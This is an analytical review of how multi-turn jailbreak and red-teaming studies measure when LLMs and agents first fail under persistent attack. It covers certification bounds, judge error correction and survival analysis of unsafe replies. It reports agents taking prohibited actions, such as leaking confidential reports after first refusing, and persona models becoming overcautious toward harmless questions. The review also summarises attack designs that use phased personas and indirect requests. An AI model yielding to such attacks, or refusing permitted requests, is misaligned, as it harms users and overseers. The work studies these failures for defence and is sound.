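Two recent methods give formal guarantees about failures over a whole conversation or over many replies, including failures too rare to appear in a small test.

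*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a way of certifying the risk in conversations. It starts with a graph in which each node is a prompt and each edge connects two prompts with related meanings. A conversation is a sequence of prompts drawn from this graph. The researchers' summary of the work describes three levels of attacker. The weakest draws each prompt independently, the next follows the edges, and the strongest adapts its path to get closer to a particular harmful query. A ChatGPT-based judge decides whether the target model's replies are catastrophic. The Clopper-Pearson method then uses the number of failed conversations to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a conversation fails.

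The bounds are on the probability that a conversation drawn at random from one of these distributions fails. At 95% confidence, the true probability will lie between the bounds in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. This holds for any model and any pattern of hazards, because the method uses only whether each conversation failed. The method requires the sampled conversations to be independent draws from the same distribution. *Lumos* (2025), a programming language for writing such specifications, builds this condition into its sampling procedure.

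Wang and colleagues found substantial risk in every model they tested. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded 70% for one distribution of cybercrime conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were among the safer models. Much of Nova Premier's result comes from its built-in filters, which often blocked questionable content. The bounds don't apply to conversations with real users, who don't draw their messages from the graph, and the upper bound is not a limit on the worst conversation. A bound on whole conversations also doesn't show when the failures happen. To bound the hazard, an experimenter would have to record the first failing turn in each conversation and apply the method at each turn to the conversations that had not yet failed.

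The second method predicts how long a model will last. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many replies a model can generate to the same prompt before one is unsafe. They call this number the time to unsafe sampling, T. Their unit is a fresh reply to one prompt, not a turn in a growing conversation. For each new prompt, the method produces a lower bound L such that

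P(T ≥ L) ≥ 90%

or whatever other level the user chooses, up to a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. If L is 200 for some prompt, the model should usually produce at least 199 safe replies before the first unsafe one.

A safe model may fail only once in a million replies, and a tester may be able to sample only ten. Davidov and colleagues first train a regression model to predict T from the text of the prompt. They then check the predictions on separate prompts, with a sampling budget for each, and measure how often an unsafe reply came before the predicted bound. They can check this only on prompts sampled as far as the bound. To make up for the others, they weight each of these prompts by one over its chance of being sampled that far, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times. If too many failures come before the bound, they lower it.

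The guarantee holds only if the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. The sampling budget also can't depend on the replies, so a tester may draw more samples for a prompt because of its wording, but can't stop early because the first replies look safe. The guarantee holds even if the regression model is inaccurate, and successive replies to the same prompt can depend on each other in any way. The theory could therefore extend to turns in a conversation with a fixed attacker, where each reply depends on the previous ones, but the experiments only draw repeated replies to fixed prompts.

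Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 99,442 prompts and about 30 million replies. Their best version came close to the 90% target at every budget they tried. But the target applies to the average over all prompts, so fewer than 90% of the highest bounds may be reliable. They also treated an automated toxicity classifier's labels as correct, because 30 million replies are too many to check by hand. C3LLM makes the same assumption about its judge.

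### When the judge is wrong

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of a perfectly safe model's replies, independently of each other, only 37% of conversations will have no flags after 100 turns, the same as if the model had a constant hazard of 1% per turn. A 1% error rate would be excellent in most single-turn tests, where it would change the score by at most one percentage point.

The experimenter can correct for such errors if the judge's error rates are known. Two are needed: the sensitivity s, which is the share of truly unsafe replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate f, the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. If the true unsafe rate among a set of replies is u, the judge will flag a share

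q = s × u + f × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives the correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as

u = (q − f) / (s − f)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged share of 5% means that 4.5% of replies are actually unsafe. If the flagged share is 1.2%, only 0.2% of replies are unsafe, and most flags are false alarms.

The judge's error rates have to be estimated from replies that people have also labeled, so they are uncertain too. If people confirm that 500 replies are safe and the judge flags five of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. A model that never fails could therefore still have 1.2% of its replies flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the usual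 sampling error. In one of its examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Even with unlimited test data, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human-labeled answers.

The correction works best on individual replies. It divides by s − f, which is small for a weak judge, and a small divisor magnifies every error, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Even a good judge has a small s − f when the unit is a long conversation. With a 1% false-positive rate per reply, it will flag 63% of safe 100-turn conversations at least once. If it catches every conversation that fails, s − f is still only 0.37, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by 2.7.

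Correcting the hazard is also complicated by conversations that wrongly stay in the group at risk after the judge misses a real failure. If the model then keeps giving unsafe replies, the judge will probably catch a later one and record the failure at that turn instead. A judge with low sensitivity therefore shifts failures to later turns and can make a falling hazard look flat. The most direct way to check this is to have people reread the flagged conversations from the beginning, along with a sample of the unflagged ones.

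#### Errors that come in groups

The 37% figure depends on false alarms being independent from turn to turn, and often they won't be. For example, the judge may be prone to false alarms on a certain topic. In the extreme case, it flags every reply in the 1% of conversations about that topic and none in the others. The false-positive rate is still 1% of replies at every turn, but survival drops to 99% at the first turn and stays there.

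An intermediate case is more misleading. Suppose that the model never fails, but one conversation in ten is about a sensitive topic, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the replies in those conversations and none elsewhere. The apparent hazard starts at 1% and falls to 0.15% by turn 20, and survival levels off at 90%. These results would wrongly suggest that the model resists persistent attackers after a few early lapses. False alarms alone can therefore produce either an exponential curve or one that flattens out. A useful control is to run the same judge on harmless conversations of the same length and plot the resulting curve. Liu and colleagues padded their long trials with harmless turns, and this control would have shown how much of the decline came from false alarms in their keyword search.

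Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a 1% false-positive rate, and a reply counts as unsafe only if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is about 0.03% per reply, and 97% of perfectly safe conversations will still count as safe after 100 turns. If the judges always make the same mistakes, only 37% will, the same as with one judge.

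In *ADVERSA*, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges. All three gave scores of 4 or 5 to each of the four unsafe replies. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or a softer one that acknowledged the topic, which doesn't affect the hazard. According to Owiredu-Ashley, though, relying on a single judge would have led to a wrong verdict in several other rounds, so an experiment with one judge might have found a different number of failures. No person labeled the replies, so "wrong" means different from the median score. Agreement among three models with similar safety training is limited evidence that they are right. One of each reply's judges was also the model that wrote it, and with only 112 replies, the pilot couldn't show whether models score their own replies more leniently.

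#### Errors that depend on the turn

All these corrections become harder if the judge's accuracy changes during the conversation. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) show in *ObjexMT* that at least one relevant ability varies with the number of turns. They gave six models 2,817 transcripts of multi-turn attacks and asked them to state the attacker's objective in one sentence. GPT-4.1 then compared each answer with the true objective, using a cutoff they had set with 300 human-labeled examples. The six models' overall accuracy ranged from 47% to 61%.

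| Share of objectives identified correctly | 1–2 turns | 3–4 turns | 5–6 turns | 7 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54% | 53% | 62% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 52% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 33% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 33% | 49% | 80% |

All six models did worst on transcripts of three or four turns and best on those of seven or more. *ObjexMT* states in its text that five or six turns are the hardest, which contradicts these numbers. Kim and colleagues suggest that attackers often restate their goal later in the conversation. The source of the transcripts probably matters as well. Average accuracy was 81% on attacks written by people but 24% on one set of machine-generated attacks, so the difference between short and long transcripts may partly reflect different kinds of attack.

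Identifying an objective differs from judging whether a reply is unsafe, and a judge that is given the objective, as in *ADVERSA*, doesn't need to infer it. Kim and colleagues recommend telling the judge the objective whenever possible. Relying on the judge's confidence is a poor substitute, because between 15% and 48% of the answers that the models gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

If the judge's sensitivity varies with the turn, the measured hazard will vary even when the true hazard is constant. A judge that catches 60% of failures in the early turns and 90% in the later ones would make a constant 5% hazard seem to rise from 3% to about 4.5%, or somewhat more if conversations with missed failures stay in the group at risk and fail again. A single pair of error rates for the whole experiment can't correct this. The experimenter needs separate human labels for early and late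 turns, and late turns take the most work to label because a person may have to read fifty messages to judge the fifty-first.

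## Are later replies less safe than earlier ones?

In most studies that label every reply, later replies are less safe than the first, but the share of safe replies doesn't fall exponentially. These studies continue each conversation after an unsafe reply, so they also show whether the model goes back to refusing.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent attacker

Salmani and Lewis ran the longest conversations. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested each model on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model played the attacker, and Llama Guard 4 judged every reply.

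In Salmani and Lewis's first experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the attacker wrote two alternative follow-ups to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, the model's sixth reply. They grew ten of these trees for each model and request, each with 2,048 paths, and stopped at depth 11 because the number of branches doubles with every message. In their second experiment, each conversation followed a single path to depth 101, the model's 51st reply. They ran 2,500 such conversations for each model and request.

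| Share of safe replies | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 | Exponential prediction for reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 0.02% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 0.1% |

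The last column extends an exponential through the first two values. Reply 51 comes 50 replies after the first, ten times the distance from reply 1 to reply 6, so the early decline should repeat ten times. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the safe share fell to 0.46/0.90, or 51%, of its starting value in the first five steps. Repeating that ten times gives

0.90 × 0.51^10 ≈ 0.001

The measured share was 0.28, more than 250 times as high. In all six cases, the safe share shrank by 9% to 16% per reply up to the sixth reply and by 0.7% to 2% per reply after that.

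Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although the starting values are imprecise. Each tree contains only two first replies, so 90% across ten trees means 18 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. (The long conversations have the same first-reply values to two decimals, so these probably come from the same 20 replies.) Even if the true value were 68%, the exponential would predict only 1.4% at reply 51. With a starting value of 90%, the safe share at reply 6 would have to be 80% instead of 46% for the prediction to match the measured 28%. The other five cases would need errors of similar size in the same direction.

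The safe share may decline slowly in later replies partly because the attacker weakens. Llama Guard labeled a growing share of the attacker's messages as safe, around half or more after the 15th to 20th reply. If the attacker was drifting from its objective, the later replies were responses to weaker attacks, and the safe share would have fallen faster under a steady attack. However, Salmani and Lewis point out that a message can look harmless and still serve a harmful goal. The measured safe share would also stay above zero if the judge missed some unsafe replies.

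The experiment used only two requests, so it can't show how common this pattern is. For these models and this attacker, though, it does rule out an exponential decay towards zero in the share of safe replies.

### What this implies for survival

Survival could still decay exponentially. A conversation with no failures is safe at every reply, so survival can't exceed the lowest safe share so far. At most 46% of GPT-OSS-20B's medical conversations were therefore free of failures after six replies, and at most 28% after 51. Survival could be far lower, because a conversation can return to safe replies after a failure, which raises the safe share but not survival.

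If failed conversations never recovered, survival would equal the safe share. The hazard would then have averaged about 12.6% per reply from the second to the sixth and about 1.1% afterwards, which is far from constant. If the hazard was constant instead, it would have to be at least 12.6% per reply to bring survival down to 46% or less by the sixth. At most 0.1% of conversations would then reach reply 51 without a failure, so nearly all the safe replies at that point would come from conversations that had failed earlier.

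A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that after a safe reply, the next reply is unsafe 16% of the time, and after an unsafe reply, the next is safe 6% of the time. If p(t) is the share of safe replies at turn t, then

p(t + 1) = 0.84 × p(t) + 0.06 × (1 − p(t))

Starting from 90%, the modeled safe share is 45% at reply 6 and 27% at reply 51, close to the measured 46% and 28%. It levels off once as many conversations are recovering as failing. Survival, the share of conversations with no failure so far, keeps shrinking by 16% per reply, to about one in 7,000 at reply 51. The close fit shows only that an exponential survival curve is compatible with the data. It isn't evidence that GPT-OSS-20B behaves this way, because a model with three adjustable numbers can easily match three measurements.

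Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery, but they report neither, and they withhold the full conversation logs to limit misuse. The sequence of safe and unsafe labels for each conversation would be enough to calculate both without the text.

### Three medical questions

Some of Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations recovered after an unsafe reply. These conversations are much shorter, but counts are published for every sequence of labels. Of the conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 1, 7.7% had a safe reply at turn 2. Of those with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 19.6% had a safe reply at turn 3. The models and the kind of pressure were different, but a recovery rate of 6% per reply would not be unusual by comparison.

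| | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 | At least one unsafe reply | Expected if turns were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 92.6% |
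| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| All models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 87.2% |

All eight models were less safe at turn 2 than at turn 1. Seven then improved at turn 3, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed the same, so the partial recovery doesn't come from pooling different models. Grok 4.3's last reply was safer than its first.

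The rise at turn 2 may have more to do with the questions than with the turn number. At turn 1, the simulated user asks directly for medication. Each later turn uses one of seven indirect approaches, and some lead to unsafe replies much more often than others. Among conversations with a safe first reply, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe when the user mentioned what someone with similar symptoms had received, compared with 21.5% when the user asked what to get at a pharmacy.

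A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the fall in unsafe replies at turn 3. If each type of question had worked as well at turn 3 as at turn 2, 53.8% of third replies in these conversations would have been unsafe, almost the same as the 53.7% at turn 2. The actual figure was 43.3%. The unsafe rate fell most for questions framed as educational, from 75.5% to 48.4%, and rose slightly for questions about dosage.

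Not every recovery makes the conversation safer in practice. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name an antibiotic for a dangerous dental infection, listed several when the user asked hypothetically, and refused again when the user asked a third time. The final reply counts as safe, but the user still had the list, and the reply included the sentence "I've already shared the antibiotic names above."

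#### The same conversations fail repeatedly

If failures at different turns were independent, the pooled rates would leave 0.736 × 0.370 × 0.469, or about 13%, of conversations with no unsafe reply, and 8.8% would be unsafe at all three turns. The observed figures were 28% and 20.5%. Failures therefore cluster in the same conversations, and multiplying the turn-level rates overstates the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply by nearly 16 percentage points.

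Part of this clustering comes from pooling weak and strong models. If turns were independent, each model's own failure rates would lead to a failure in 81.6% of conversations on average, so differences between models account for about a third of the gap. But every model also failed in fewer conversations than independence predicts. Some scenarios may be more likely than others to draw unsafe replies. The share of conversations with a failure ranged from 58% for fever in infants to 82% for complicated sexually transmitted infections. An unsafe reply may also make the next one more likely. At turn 3, 74.2% of replies were unsafe if the previous one had been unsafe, and 12.1% if it had been safe, but such a difference would appear under either explanation.

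#### The 61.4% collapse rate

Jamil and Schmitt also report that 61.4% of conversations "collapsed" after a safe start. This percentage is based on the 2,915 conversations whose first reply was strictly safe, which excludes a few whose first reply gave away some relevant information without making it usable. Of the 2,915, 1,565 had their first unsafe reply at turn 2 and 224 at turn 3. The collapse rate is cumulative, counting all 1,789 of these failures.

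The word "collapse" suggests a lasting change, but 405 of the 1,565 conversations that failed at turn 2 were safe again at turn 3. The collapse rate also covers two turns, so comparing it with the 26.4% of replies that were unsafe at turn 1 would be misleading. If both turns had the same hazard as the first, the collapse rate would be 46%. The actual overall rate is well above this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is more than double the rate implied by its first turn (96.2% against 44.9%). But Grok 4.3's is slightly lower than its first turn implies (24.4% against 27.4%), and Llama 4 Maverick's is about the same (79.5% against 79.8%). For these two models, the collapse rate alone is no evidence that later turns were more dangerous than the first.

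The exact percentages also depend on the experimental setup. In an earlier round of tests with less uniform settings, GPT-5.4's unsafe rate at turn 3 was 19 points higher. With uniform settings, every model still did worse at turn 2 than at turn 1.

### A sharp drop after the fourth turn

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under an attack that uses false premises and faulty logic, safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell substantially after the fourth, especially in dialogues about aggression and about self-harm or abuse. The benchmark contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in Chinese and English, built around seven types of attack, but the turn-by-turn results are for this one. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the tested model recognizes the risk, handles it and stays consistent.

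Cao and colleagues call this pattern a "phase transition". They say each harmless turn makes the context slightly less safe, until the model crosses a critical threshold.

Scores may drop in later turns simply because the harmful request usually comes late in the scripts. The people who wrote the user's messages typically began with broad questions and moved on to specific ones. In one example, the conversation is about preventing child abuse until the last question, which asks how abusers hurt their children. Another type of attack first asks for constructive advice and then for the reverse. If most dialogues reach the harmful part around turn 4, scores will drop there even if the model would have handled the same request just as badly at turn 1. Lining up the dialogues at the harmful request, rather than by turn number, would show how much of the drop remains.

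The conversation history is also artificial, because at each turn the tested model receives a fixed transcript in which GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote the earlier replies. Its score at turn 5 doesn't depend on what it would have written at turns 1 to 4, so its own concessions can't accumulate. We therefore can't use these scores to calculate survival for a conversation that the tested model actually had. The transcript may still contain another model's concessions, because reviewers selected dialogues partly for how well the attack worked.

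The later averages also cover a different set of dialogues. The writers ended a dialogue when the attack had clearly succeeded or failed, or when it was long enough, so the average at turn 5 doesn't include three-turn dialogues. If the longer dialogues were harder from the start, the average would fall at later turns even if no dialogue became less safe.

### Later replies can also be safer

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models a character to play in long dialogues and found that they refused more unsafe questions as the conversation went on. At first, they were more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without a character, but they gradually approached the ordinary models' behavior, possibly because they were playing the role less. In conversations focused on the character, the models also refused more harmless questions over time, so part of the increase was overcaution.

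How safety declines over a conversation seems to depend heavily on when the pressure comes. Salmani and Lewis's attacker pursues the harmful goal from the start, and most of the decline occurs within six replies, after which safety keeps falling slowly for many more. Jamil and Schmitt's user switches to indirect questions at turn 2, and the unsafe rate jumps at that turn before partly recovering. The dialogues of Cao and colleagues tend to become specific late, which is also when safety drops. In none of these studies does safety fall by a constant proportion per turn, and only Salmani and Lewis's covers enough turns to test for exponential decay over a long conversation.

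## When does the first failure come?

Salmani and Lewis report how safe each reply is, but not when a conversation first fails. Studies of the first failure differ in how they define failure, whether they measure time in turns or in some larger unit, and when they stop testing. None of the five studies compared here establishes that survival decays exponentially. The clearest evidence that the hazard changes comes from a study of wrong answers, not unsafe replies.

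### Attempts instead of turns

*Helpful to a Fault* tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search or email, and counts how many attack plans it takes before one works. Its testing framework, STING, has 176 test cases, made from 44 harmful tasks worded four ways each. For each case, a language model writes up to ten plans, called strategies. Each strategy gives the attacker a harmless-looking persona and divides the task into phases. The attacker has up to ten turns to get the agent through every phase, and it adapts its messages when the agent refuses or does only part of the work. If the agent completes the last phase, that counts as a failure, and testing of that case stops.

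In English, Qwen3-Next failed in 150 of the 176 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 105 and GPT-5.1 in 78. To show how quickly these failures came, the researchers plot a discovery curve, Dis(s), which is the share of cases in which one of the first s strategies has worked. This is cumulative failure, with strategies in place of turns. They summarize each curve as restricted mean jailbreak discovery (a jailbreak is a successful attack):

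RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

RMJD is the area under the discovery curve, so an early failure adds more to it than a late one. Suppose half of all cases fail by the tenth strategy. RMJD is 5 if all those failures occur at the first strategy, 0.5 if they all occur at the tenth, and about 3.0 if the hazard is constant. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore have very different scores. But, like restricted mean survival time, RMJD doesn't show the shape of the hazard.

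By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the most vulnerable, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same at different numbers of strategies. The confidence intervals around the curves are probably too narrow, because their calculation counts four wordings of one task as four independent cases.

Each strategy begins a new conversation, so the agent doesn't see the earlier attempts. Ten strategies can add up to 100 turns, but no conversation lasts longer than ten. We therefore couldn't infer from even a constant hazard per strategy whether a reply at turn 10 is more dangerous than one at turn 1. Dividing the hazard per strategy by the number of turns wouldn't show this either, because the hazard can vary between turns for other reasons. A plan with four phases can't succeed before turn 4, so its hazard per turn is zero at first and then jumps, even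 if the conversation history has no effect on the agent.

The hazard per strategy probably falls as more strategies are tried. The researchers ran the same ten plans in seven languages, and GPT-5.1 failed in 44% to 53% of cases in each language. If the results in different languages were independent, GPT-5.1 would have failed in at least one language in about 99% of cases, but it did so in only 77%. In the other 23%, it withstood all 70 attempts. Some cases are evidently much harder to break than others, so the easy ones fail first and the average hazard of the rest drops. The later attempts were also translations of the same ten plans, and 70 different plans might have caused more failures.

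A second score, which gives partial credit for each harmful step, also suggests that failures come early. After five strategies, the five models' scores were 87% to 94% of their values after ten. At a constant hazard, only 54% to 72% of the failures within ten strategies would come in the first five. The comparison is rough because a plan can earn partial credit without succeeding.

#### Does the attacker's language change the hazard?

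To compare languages, the researchers use a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data. It estimates a hazard ratio for each language relative to English. A ratio of 2 would mean that the next strategy is twice as likely to work in that language as in English. The model compares languages within the same harmful task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the result. The hazard can change freely from one strategy to the next, but the model assumes that the ratio between languages stays the same.

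The agents showed no consistent pattern across languages, although earlier studies found that chatbots were easier to attack in languages with little training data. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% intervals were above 1 in French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). For Qwen3-Next, they were below 1 in Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). All six of GPT-5.1's intervals included 1. With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one interval that excludes 1, so some of these differences are probably real.

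An agent can have a low hazard ratio because it fails at harmful tasks, even if it doesn't refuse them more often. In Telugu, Qwen3-Next took slightly more of the harmful steps than in English, but it used its tools badly and often failed to achieve the attacker's goal. When it failed, the judge recorded no jailbreak, because only a completed harmful task counted as one.

### Longer limits, more failures

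Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) also study agents in *BLINDSPOT*, but they count turns. They tested 13 models in simulated workplaces, with conversations averaging 14.7 turns. A failure is an action that the scenario's policy prohibits, such as sending a confidential report to an outsider without valid approval. They repeated the test with limits of one, four and eight turns. The predictions in the fourth column come from applying the doubling test to the four-turn results.

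| Share of conversations with a failure | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns, predicted | 8 turns, measured | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 42% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 58% | 47% | 58% |

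For the weaker models, failures accumulated more slowly than they would under a constant hazard. Mistral Large 3's hazard would be 18% at turn 1, about 7% per turn from turn 2 to turn 4, and 5% per turn from turn 5 to turn 8. For the strongest models, the percentages are too small and too heavily rounded to show how the hazard changes from turn to turn.

This calculation assumes that the turn limits mark successive points in the same conversations, and they probably don't. In one published attack template, the simulated user makes only legitimate requests at first and then escalates. An agent can hardly fail at turn 1 of such an attack, yet Mistral Large 3 failed in 18% of one-turn tests. The template also gives the simulated user the current turn and the turn limit, so the user may attack sooner when the limit is short. If so, the figures show how much an attacker gains from having more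 turns to plan with, rather than the hazard at each turn of a long conversation.

Asif and colleagues also report when 16 failures occurred. None came in the first four turns, three had occurred by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13 and all 16 by turn 19. They conclude that short tests miss many failures. But across the 13 models, the four-turn test produced about half as many failures as the full-length test. If the 16 were a random sample of those failures, the chance that none came in the first four turns would be below one in 100,000, so the 16 must come from a different or unusual set of conversations. Their timing also can't show whether the hazard rose, because that requires the number of conversations still at risk at each turn.

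Asif and colleagues found that some agents refused at first but carried out the prohibited action later in the same conversation. This was rare for the strongest models and much more common for the weaker ones. One reason may be that the simulated user reads each reply and changes its approach after a refusal. When the researchers hid the replies from it, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 22% to 11% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 4% to 1%. Part of the hazard in a long conversation therefore comes from what the attacker learns from the model's replies.

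Repeating whole conversations gave a result similar to STING's. GPT-4o failed in 23% of test configurations on a single run, and in 42% on at least one of five runs. If the runs were independent and every configuration equally difficult, it would have failed at least once in 73% of configurations.

#### A trend over only three limits

*SAGE* also compares different turn limits. Its failure rate is the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, so cumulative failure is the right quantity to fit. The overall rates were 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% for limits of five, six and seven turns. As shown earlier, a constant hazard and a straight line fit these rates equally well, so they can't confirm *SAGE*'s description of the decline in safety as "almost linear".

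The rates also come from different conversations about different requests. The researchers generated 900 opening requests automatically, divided them evenly among the three limits, and put each one to seven models, all now old. Each limit therefore has about 2,100 conversations but only about 300 requests. The Llama-2 models failed slightly less often with seven turns than with six, possibly because the requests at the longer limit were easier, or by chance.

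*SAGE* reports a statistically significant difference only between the limits of five and seven turns, and even that significance depends on how similarly the models respond to the same request. If the 2,100 conversations at each limit were independent, the difference of 2.2 percentage points would be about 2.8 standard errors. If conversations about the same request had a correlation of 0.3, it would be only 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

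The overall rate also combines very different situations. A general chatbot failed in 23.6% of conversations under the sexual-content policy, compared with 1.7% for a financial assistant under the misinformation policy. A constant hazard that fits the overall rate therefore isn't evidence that the hazard is constant in either situation. If *SAGE* reported the turn of each first failure, readers could calculate a hazard from the seven-turn conversations alone.

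### Wrong answers under pressure

*Time-To-Inconsistency* has a better design for studying timing. Each conversation starts with a factual or academic question that the model answers correctly. The user then challenges the answer for up to eight rounds, for instance by asking "Are you sure?", claiming to be an expert or pretending that the model had given a different answer. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations that are still correct after round 8 are censored. The data cover 700 questions, nine models and 36,951 turns. The results bear on safety only by analogy, because a model that abandons a correct answer will not necessarily help build a weapon.

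The paper describes the risk as accelerating. It gives no hazard for individual rounds, but its figures allow a rough check. In a test of 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average at round 5.7. If a constant hazard had produced 88 failures by round 8, it would have been about 11.6% per round, and the average failure would have come at round 3.9. Even if the failures had been spread evenly over the eight rounds, the average would have been round 4.5. Failures were therefore concentrated in the later rounds, so the hazard rose in this sample.

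It isn't clear how well these 140 conversations represent the rest, since the fifth of the data set aside for testing should contain more than 800. If the eight challenges always come in the same order, the later ones may simply be more persuasive.

The paper's own argument for acceleration is weaker. It relies on Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Accelerated failure time models, which treat each factor as stretching or shrinking the time to failure, scored better than Cox models in the last rounds. But one of them scored 0.000 at round 8, which would require almost perfect predictions of which conversations survive, and the same model ordered pairs of conversations correctly only 87% of the time. The late scores may therefore reflect how the calculation handles conversations that reach the limit.

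#### Abrupt and accumulated drift

The best-known result of *Time-To-Inconsistency* concerns changes in the user's messages. The researchers convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they define drift between two consecutive messages as

D = 1 − cos(e₁, e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the two lists. D is 0 when the messages mean the same thing by this measure and 1 when they are unrelated. Large jumps went with a much higher hazard. The hazard ratio was about 4.7 for GPT-4o, and in the other type of model, drift cut its expected time to failure to about 15%. Accumulated drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, seemed to protect the models. It lengthened the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

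The topic of these conversations never changes, although the paper interprets the jumps as abrupt changes of meaning. After the opening question, the user sends only stock challenges. Drift is large when one kind of challenge follows a very different kind, for example when the user asks "Are you sure?" and then proposes a specific wrong answer. The higher hazard may therefore come from the more persuasive challenges rather than from the jump. Separating the two effects would require sending the same challenge after different messages.

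The protective effect is even less certain. Accumulated drift can only grow, so longer conversations tend to have more of it. The accelerated failure time models summarize drift over the whole conversation. If that summary stops at the first failure, long survival will produce high drift, and the models will show a protective effect that doesn't exist. The Cox models avoid this problem by comparing conversations at the same round, but a conversation may survive several large jumps because the model knew the question well from the start. The paper also contradicts the claim that accumulated drift is protective by describing the quarter of conversations with the most of it as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

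### The first failure after safety training

Safety training can delay the first failure. *SaFeR-Steer* trains two small models that process both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on multi-turn attacks. The models first learn from conversations in which another model gives safe and helpful replies. Then a "tutor" model scores each of their replies and writes the next attack in response. The reward for a whole conversation is

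R = λ × (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) × (average turn score)

where λ is between 0 and 1. A single bad reply therefore reduces the reward, even if all the others are good.

A reply counts as a failure if its safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, is below 2. Before training, Kaplan-Meier survival dropped quickly over ten turns and often fell below 50%. After training, survival was higher for both models on all five test sets. The share of conversations with an average safety score of at least 2.8 rose from 12.6% to 55.6% for the smaller model and from 24.7% to 64.9% for the larger one. The smaller model's improvement wasn't limited to the researchers' own style of attack, since attacks in SafeMT, an independent test, also succeeded less often at every conversation length.

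*SaFeR-Steer* shows that training shifts failures to later turns, but this doesn't mean that the hazard has changed shape. If training cut a constant hazard from 20% to 5% per turn, failures would also come later on average, and survival would still be exponential. The test conversations also affect the hazard's shape, because they begin safely and introduce the risk at different turns.

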